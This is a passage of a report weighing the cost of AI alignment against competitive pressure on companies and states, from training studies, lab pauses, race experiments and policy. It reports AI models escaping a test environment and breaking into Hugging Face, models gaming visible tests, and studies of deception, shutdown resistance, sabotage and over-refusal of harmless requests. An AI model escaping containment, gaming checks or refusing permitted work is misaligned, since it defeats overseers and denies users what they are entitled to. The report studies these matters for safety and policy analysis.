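g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

This is the closest change to the original that doesn't harm reasoning when the step is very small, though larger steps can still do some harm. When Sun, Liu and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

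Small gains in these tables are weak evidence that safety training improves performance. The 14-billion-parameter model gained half a point on average across five tests, but one test was a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and the model solved one more than before. Without that problem, its average would have fallen slightly. Some larger gains are also hard to attribute to safety training. Chen and colleagues found that an older method, which trains a model on short refusals, raised another model's score on graduate-level science questions from 51 to 59 percent. Refusals can't teach science, so the rise probably has another cause, such as a change in how the model lays out its answers.

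The comparison also favours the newer methods. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming problems at the same time as on safety, then compared it with a model that had received neither kind of training. A lab that skipped alignment could still train its model on the mathematics and programming problems, and that model might score higher than the aligned one. The alignment tax could therefore be positive even if the aligned model's scores rose during training.

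Reasoning tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The short refusals that improved the science score also made the model refuse 38 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from less than 1 percent. Chen and colleagues' own method kept this figure at about 1 percent. Sun, Liu and colleagues' method raised the rate of such refusals from 5 to 22 percent across three tests, even after they added training to prevent them.

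Reducing the performance lost to alignment can make training take longer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes conflicting changes in a similar way. Ordinary safety training lowered one model's score for following instructions from 67 to 57 percent, and the method brought it back up to 60. In the paper's comparison of training times, the method lengthened safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. That increase is minor for a large developer, because safety training on this scale is tiny compared with the rest of a model's training.

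All these studies train models to refuse harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what this report means by alignment. It tests whether models would deceive their developers, seek power or resist shutdown. In one question, the model designs its successor and chooses whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with about 1 percent invented documents about AI systems that behave well in such situations. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent.

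Tice and colleagues describe the effect on general capability as "marginal". The average score on seven tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when they added the documents throughout training, and to 47 percent when they added them only near the end, which still gave most of the benefit. The larger drop is about 8 percent of the original score, not far below the 10 percent tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. The researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance, because each model took about 20,000 hours on advanced chips. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

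### Delay

The pauses that companies announced in 2026 are shorter than the release delays that Leike described for GPT-3, but they measure something different.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares models for release. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run and much of its research on Astra on hold, so two weeks is a minimum estimate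 of the delay.

In late September, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont does not give the length of the delay. Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

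If a head start is worth as much as Gan assumes, a lab that kept going while its rival paused for two weeks would win about 51 percent of the time, rising to 53 percent for a six-week pause. Both figures are well below the 60 percent at which skipping alignment becomes worthwhile in the two-lab game.

Part of this time went into building new safeguards, which OpenAI said "required substantial engineering work" and came at great cost in its case. A developer that already had working methods would avoid most of that delay. But the pauses don't include the routine testing that precedes every release, some of which would remain even with perfect methods. Companies can do much of this testing while they prepare a product in other ways, so only the part that delays a launch counts as a tax.

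### Does alignment pay for itself?

A company earns little from a system it can't deploy. If people believed that a new AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, governments would probably forbid its release, and the company's board and employees might refuse to go ahead. Even at much lower levels of risk, few businesses would give important work to a model that might break the law. On this view, a developer that wants to win should spend heavily on alignment, because unsolved alignment problems will be the main obstacle to deploying its most capable systems. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument.

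The two-lab game can show how strict society would need to be with labs that skip alignment. Suppose a skipper wins 80 percent of the time, but the authorities might block its system before it does any harm, in which case an aligned rival takes the prize. Without blocking, a lab facing an aligned rival expects 64 from skipping and 50 from aligning, so skipping becomes the worse choice once the chance of a block exceeds 22 percent. At that level, aligning is also better against a rival that skips. Even moderate scrutiny could therefore outweigh a large alignment tax, as long as the authorities can tell which lab skipped.

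Competition may also improve alignment without help from the authorities. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better alignment tools. One is Petri, an AI agent that tries to provoke a model into deception or sabotage in realistic scenarios, while another model scores the result. Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that this gives researchers "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score they can improve step by step. Scores for misaligned behaviour in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved during 2025, even as the models became more capable.

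Rinehart himself says xAI is "a different story altogether". It competes in the same market, so competition alone can't be enough to produce good alignment. The timing doesn't show that competition caused the improvement at the other companies either, since they also employ researchers who worry about misalignment for its own sake. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

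Anthropic makes a more specific claim that early safety work saves time. In August it said that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, developers would recover part of the tax through fewer interruptions. But Anthropic was claiming an advantage over a rival, and three months later it announced its own delay, although not in response to any particular incident.

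Customer demand could also make alignment profitable, because people prefer a model that does what they ask. But they can only pay for differences they notice. If a model sabotages one task in a million, and only when a great deal is at stake, a business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has about a 1 percent chance of encountering sabotage that year. The business has little reason to pay more for a model without this flaw, or to accept a slightly slower one.

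*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, mentions cases in which leading models exploited the visible tests of their work instead of completing the task. A customer who checked only whether the tests passed would miss the failure. Developers face a similar problem when they train against a safety score. The survey concludes that such scores can improve while the properties they are meant to represent remain uncertain. This is a reason for caution about the progress Rinehart describes and about the authorities' ability to recognise a lab that skipped alignment.

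Public failures can reveal some things about a developer's models that customers and competitors couldn't have learned from ordinary use, as the break-in at Hugging Face did for OpenAI's models. But this information comes only after a failure, and only if people can detect and survive it.

The tax can therefore be negative for one part of alignment and positive for another. A model that follows instructions and doesn't delete a customer's files is easier to sell, so developers will usually invest in these behaviours. Preventing rare sabotage, or bad behaviour that appears only when a model has a real chance to escape control, brings in much less revenue. Developers could sincerely say that alignment is good for business while skipping the part that matters most for preventing a catastrophe.

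### Systems more capable than today's

Refusal training reduces performance only slightly, partly because today's models need to learn so little from it. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests effectively. They think safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has, presumably from the human writing in its training data. Fu and colleagues' method also depends on this existing knowledge, since the frozen copy can correct the model only if the right instructions make the copy safer.

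A system that surpasses human experts may have no such behaviour to activate. It could propose a hundred thousand lines of code, or a plan for a new kind of laboratory, that nobody can fully check. People would then be unable to tell it which answers were safe, but the training methods measured here need a person or a trusted model to do that. Alignment might then require slower checking by other AI systems, or limits on what the system may do, and the cost of either could be far above 1 or 20 percent. The cost could also be lower if capable AI systems take over most of the alignment research.

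Past reductions in the tax don't settle which is more likely. Engineers cut the cost of Anthropic's filters by improving them, but the filters' task hardly changed. When OpenAI's models became better at hacking, the company needed new safeguards, and its computing bill for the riskiest work rose by a fifth. If the tax rises with each jump in capability and falls in between, it will tend to be highest when systems are newest, which is also when a lead over competitors is most valuable.

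## Whether AI companies skip safety measures they already have

The labs in the two-lab game follow their payoffs exactly, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave by paying volunteers to race each other online.

### A race between volunteers

Each volunteer ran an imaginary company with one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The player whose company had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned a few points per round: 1 each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and 2.4 against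 0.6 if only one played Unsafe.

Playing Unsafe made a winner more likely to suffer a setback at the end and lose all its points, but losers faced no setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

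Safe was therefore a known method that always worked, but it reduced a player's speed by a third. The volunteers skipped it 58 percent of the time. This figure and the main regressions are based on 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

People played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether their group's maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent. Each person's taste for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, didn't predict how they played.

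The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table compares a player's expected points in a nine-round race with what the volunteers did.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe choices in the experiment | 64% | 56% | 56% |

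Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, playing Unsafe in one move out of nine brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it wins the whole prize instead of half. The temptation to cut safety slightly is therefore almost the same in all three groups. It arises because the smallest lead wins everything, a rule that Armstrong and colleagues also assume. The loser gets the same few points whether or not the winner suffers a setback, which corresponds to full enmity.

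With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always play Unsafe do slightly better than two who always play Safe, so playing Unsafe was hardly a mistake there. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing their first results. Its members played Unsafe more often than the other groups did, but the difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The groups also differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two.

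### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found other patterns by exploring the data without a registered prediction. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. For example, a player who has just played Safe in a level race might have a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe next if the rival also played Safe. In the main regressions, that player's chance is about 65 percent if the rival played Unsafe instead. In a regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, it is only 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

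The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raises a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). The estimates also suggest that people who had just played Unsafe were slightly more likely to play it again if they were ahead.

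Everyone in the experiment had a rival and raced for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the skipping was due to competition. The unsafe option also earned more points in each round, which might have tempted players even without a rival. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that ruin everybody. People playing for £2 may also treat risk very differently than a company's board would.

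### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. The share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent.

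Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk much more than people did. It almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. At every level of risk, individual people ranged from nearly always playing Safe to nearly always playing Unsafe, while each model kept to a narrower range. This variety matters in a race because the winner isn't a typical competitor. Human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers, as expected, since Unsafe moves are faster.

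It is unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as keen on risk instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In this game at least, a company that let an AI system choose its precautions would largely get the level of caution it asked for. The results are exploratory and provide little evidence about what level a company would ask for.

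### Declining to stop when safeguards aren't ready

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, if companies and governments continued as before. With practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to below 10 percent. These are opinions about the pressure, and companies' decisions are better evidence of whether they give in to it.

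A carmaker skips a safety measure if it leaves out seat belts to save money, but not if it sells cars before anybody has invented seat belts, even if waiting would be wiser. Competition can cause both decisions, but inventing an effective seat belt solves only the second problem.

Anthropic's best-known retreat on safety is mostly of the second kind. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company set out which safeguards its models would need at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

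Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments didn't seem sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

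In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The first part of this argument matches the two-lab game, where one lab's care achieves little. But any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument. If they all use it, none of them will pause, even though at least some are wrong to think they are more careful than their rivals.

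In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training more dangerous models if adequate safeguards weren't ready, though it didn't remove a known safeguard from its models. Safeguards may be unready because nobody knows how to build them, or because the company knows how but needs more time, such as another six months. In the second case, a company that keeps training more dangerous models in the meantime is skipping a known safety method for that period. The old commitment ruled this out, and the new policy doesn't rule it out in the same way. The change is not itself evidence that Anthropic has skipped safeguards it knows how to build.

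The July 2026 version of Anthropic's rules still addresses competitors, in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Weakening safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI's policy comes closer to letting the company actually skip safety measures. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the other developer's).

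Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. In 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements and kept the earlier framework as the foundation of its approach. Axios later reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

The clause explicitly allows OpenAI to respond to a rival's behaviour by weakening safeguards that it knows how to build. This doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment, outsiders will know when it uses the clause.

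The condition about overall risk is much easier to meet for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival's model helps anyone build a weapon, removing the filter from an equally capable model adds little danger, because criminals could already use the rival's. But each additional model that might escape its developers' control adds its own danger. If two models each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to drop alignment methods, even by OpenAI's own standard.

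### A known precaution that came late

OpenAI's test environments may offer a clearer example of a company skipping known precautions. Software engineers have long isolated untrusted programs from the internet, and the idea of monitoring AI models for bad behaviour also predates 2026. Yet OpenAI strengthened both precautions only in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the new safeguards took substantial engineering work, so a version that could contain large groups of capable AI agents may not have been available earlier.

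Competition could have caused the delay by leaving engineers too little time for this work. OpenAI could also have underestimated the danger, like the overconfident team that takes half the necessary precautions and believes it is safe. Later events fit the second explanation better. Soon after the break-in, OpenAI accepted a computing overhead of about 20 percent for monitoring, although the break-in hadn't made monitoring any less demanding. This evidence isn't decisive, because the break-in also drew attention from the public and the authorities, which made it riskier to go without safeguards.

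Other companies had similar weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that less severe incidents of the same kind had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In September, after Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

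### Slowing down alone

Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three steps:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
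- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic used the training delay to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic delayed its models to make time for this safety work, which included both methods that were already available and methods that needed more research.

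Amodei mentioned competition to show how large a disadvantage the delay would be. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits.

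If Anthropic falls only three days behind an otherwise equal rival, the rival would win 50.2 percent of the time under Gan's assumption about the value of a head start. That advantage is far too small to make skipping the precaution worthwhile in the two-lab game. Anthropic's training delay is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't force companies to skip every precaution, but weak evidence that they would accept one that set them back much further.

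The pause in releases may cost more, since a company can't sell a model it hasn't released. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in presenting the company this way, but the claim is plausible for a company holding back finished products.

If Anthropic continues the 14-day wait, it could matter more than the training delay. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.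 The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

In the same essay, Amodei recommends an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. Race models predict that a company will accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too, because it then doesn't fall behind them. But Anthropic describes its shorter wait as an experiment and a first step, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

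### Competing to be careful

Competition can also spread safety measures. Amodei writes that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect among customers and in the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

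If a company would lose some of its best researchers by skipping a safety method, the method can be worth using even if it slows the company down. Amodei's account is first-hand, but his company benefits from this reputation, and he gives no figures. He also accepts that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

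The mechanism depends on candidates knowing what a company does. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily find out whether engineers isolated last week's test environment properly. The public record also gives limited evidence about skipped precautions, because companies announce their delays and policy revisions but have no reason to publicise a precaution they quietly leave out.

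Anthropic has taken one step that could reveal skipped safety measures. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later encouraged this across the industry. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, examine its training methods and finished models, and report incidents. They had begun work by late November.

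## Whether states would skip them

A race between states may end differently from a race between companies that face the same alignment tax, for several reasons. One is that a government can order every company on its territory to admit inspectors, but nobody can order a government to admit them.

### What changes when the competitors are states

Enmity can be much higher between states than between companies, because a government that loses the race may fear that a hostile power will dominate its country for good. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but its owners and employees still live under the same laws.

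Suppose two states play the two-lab game, and the loser, who got nothing before, now gets 100 × (1 − e) unless there is a disaster, where e is enmity. A state that skips alignment still has an 80 percent chance of beating one that doesn't. If e is below about 0.53, a state that expects its rival to align does best by aligning too. If e is below about 0.17, it does best by aligning whatever it expects. Two states that think defeat is 40 percent as bad as a disaster could therefore both accept a large alignment tax if they trust each other, but trust would not be enough if they thought defeat was 80 percent as bad.

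States also have no regulator above them. A 22 percent chance that the authorities would block an unaligned system was enough to make two labs align theirs, but no authority can reliably block a system built by the United States or China.

States can also keep secrets more easily than companies can. Companies earn money by releasing models, which outsiders can then test, but an army may never release its models and can classify its plans. The longer states can hide what they are doing, the harder mutual restraint should be to sustain, as with firms that match each other's pace.

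Military use weakens some of the commercial reasons for care. If a competitor's drone has a better safety record, a general can't switch suppliers in the middle of a war. Generals still want weapons that obey orders, so armies will pay for some kinds of alignment, but like businesses they may overlook rare failures.

A government has reason to count far more of the damage from a disaster than a company does, because it is responsible for hundreds of millions of citizens, or more than a billion in China's case. It can also pay for safety work that no shareholder would fund. But political leaders may not actually weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a visible military advantage.

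### When the state that is behind gambles

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete for a technology that would give the first to use it successfully a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, both know how advanced the other is. Each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait, which teams in the "Racing to the Precipice" model can't do. The more capable version is more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

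If nobody wins and there is no disaster, the race continues, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up to the next of three levels of knowledge. At the top level it can deploy the technology without danger, which is the reason to wait. At the bottom level it can deploy only one version, which is at the limit of what the state understands. The payoffs are the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that each is one unit lower: 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

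An example with invented numbers illustrates what the state that is behind will do. Suppose that each time it deploys its technology, it has a 5 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The leader's technology is just as powerful, but the leader understands it better and has a 14 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens, and both can try again. Learning is so slow that one of these attempts will almost certainly settle the race before either state reaches the top level.

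If the trailing state stays out, the leader wins 14 times out of 15 and causes a disaster the other time. With enmity at 0.8, the trailing state loses 0.81 on average. If its own attempt settles the race instead, it wins one time in three and otherwise causes a disaster, for an average loss of 0.67. It therefore makes the attempt, even though disaster is the more likely result.

With enmity at 0.5, the state loses only 0.53 by staying out, so it waits. It also waits at the higher enmity if it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 1 percent per attempt, because ten out of eleven decisive attempts would end in disaster. So a state gambles when enmity is high and it is close enough to have a real chance of winning.

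When the weaker state does gamble, each state is equally likely to settle the race, and the overall risk of disaster is 37 percent. If the weaker state then catches up with the leader, it can use the safer version too, and the risk falls to 7 percent. Stafford and colleagues emphasise this result, that the shared risk between bitter rivals can fall when the weaker one catches up. Between less hostile rivals, catching up raises the risk, because a state that was waiting starts to deploy the technology before anyone has mastered it.

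In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, close races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public, because even the smallest lead decides who wins. In the newer model, a state can win from behind, and a state that learns more can get the same performance at less risk. The newer result also requires that equal rivals aren't tempted by a more powerful version. In the example, they would turn down a version with a 15 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, but they might accept it if its chance of winning were much higher.

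The state that is behind in this model isn't skipping alignment in the sense used here, since it doesn't yet know a safer way to get the same performance. It refuses to wait until it learns one. If everyone already knew how to align AI, ignorance would no longer be a reason to gamble, but a state with fewer chips or weaker models could still skip the methods to make up the difference. (Partial improvements in safety can also tempt states into riskier deployments in this model.)

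Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones suggests that China is close enough to keep racing. If the model is a good guide, China's willingness to gamble then depends mostly on how bad its leaders think an American victory would be.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Trinity, the first nuclear test, is an example of a government going ahead despite a possible danger to the whole world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse. Their fusion would release more heat, and the reaction could spread through the atmosphere.

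Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the scientists responded. Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific director of the bomb project, took a train to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two concluded they needed more experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the explosion would not reach the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not completely rule out the possibility.

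A fire in the atmosphere can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. Fast electrons in the gas give off X-rays, which escape because air at normal density lets them through. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated that the losses were always greater than the gains. They had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, so they based their estimate on the size of the nuclei. This was pessimistic, as later experiments found that fusion was less likely than they had assumed.

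They wrote this report in 1946, the year after the test, but much of the work was older. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* dates further calculations to 1943 and 1944. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". At the test site, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. The physicist Emilio Segrè, who was also there, later described his terror that it would happen, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*.

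The people who had done the calculations thought the danger was practically zero, although some of their colleagues were still afraid. The project did skip one precaution. Oppenheimer and Compton had wanted experiments in 1942, but the test went ahead on theory alone, and the United States built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion only in the early 1950s, when it was planning much larger bombs. Going ahead without the measurement was less reckless than it sounds, because a pessimistic assumption can partly make up for missing data.

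Fear of a German bomb explains much of why the Manhattan Project began and moved so fast. The fear was exaggerated. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. The Americans did not know this. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may increase the risk by putting too much into capability.

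But the fear can't explain the Trinity test. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier, in May 1945. By then the United States was trying to end the war with Japan, and officials wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. No rival was about to test a bomb first, since the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949.

The case is therefore poor evidence that competition makes states accept a known risk of catastrophe. Those in charge thought the risk was small, and their original competitor had already lost. It is better evidence that a project started because of a race can continue after the race is over.

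### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

American policy puts speed first. In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. But the plan also gives priority to safety work, including model testing, biosecurity and interpretability (research into how models work internally), according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies.

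The US military has made the clearest official statement about trading safety for speed. In a memo to senior Pentagon leaders, the head of the Department of War (2026) wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to make new AI models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

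This may not be a decision to skip alignment, though it looks like one. The memo does not define "alignment", and in a passage about how quickly the department works, the word might refer to agreement between offices. The orders also concern models that companies have already trained, tested and released. They give the military less time to check how a model behaves in a command centre or a weapon, but they don't ask companies to leave anything out of training. Still, an official who wanted three months for such checks would have to explain why the 30-day target shouldn't apply.

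The government relies on voluntary promises from the companies themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for outside evaluators and board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

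China's president, Xi Jinping, used more cautious language at his summit with Trump the same month. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control". A sentence in a welcoming speech commits China to very little and doesn't reveal how the Chinese military tests its systems, so comparing it with an internal Pentagon memo doesn't show that China is more careful.

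At the summit, the two governments did agree to set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

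Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
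- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Independent checks would matter most in a race, because a state that would align its AI if its rival did needs a way to find out whether the rival has. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has also said that international dialogue must not turn into global governance.

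Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a briefing that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So current policy is an uncertain guide to what governments would do if alignment were solved. A government that won't slow down for methods that may not work might still adopt one that clearly did, especially if it caused a delay of only a few weeks.

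### Does either government think the winner takes all?

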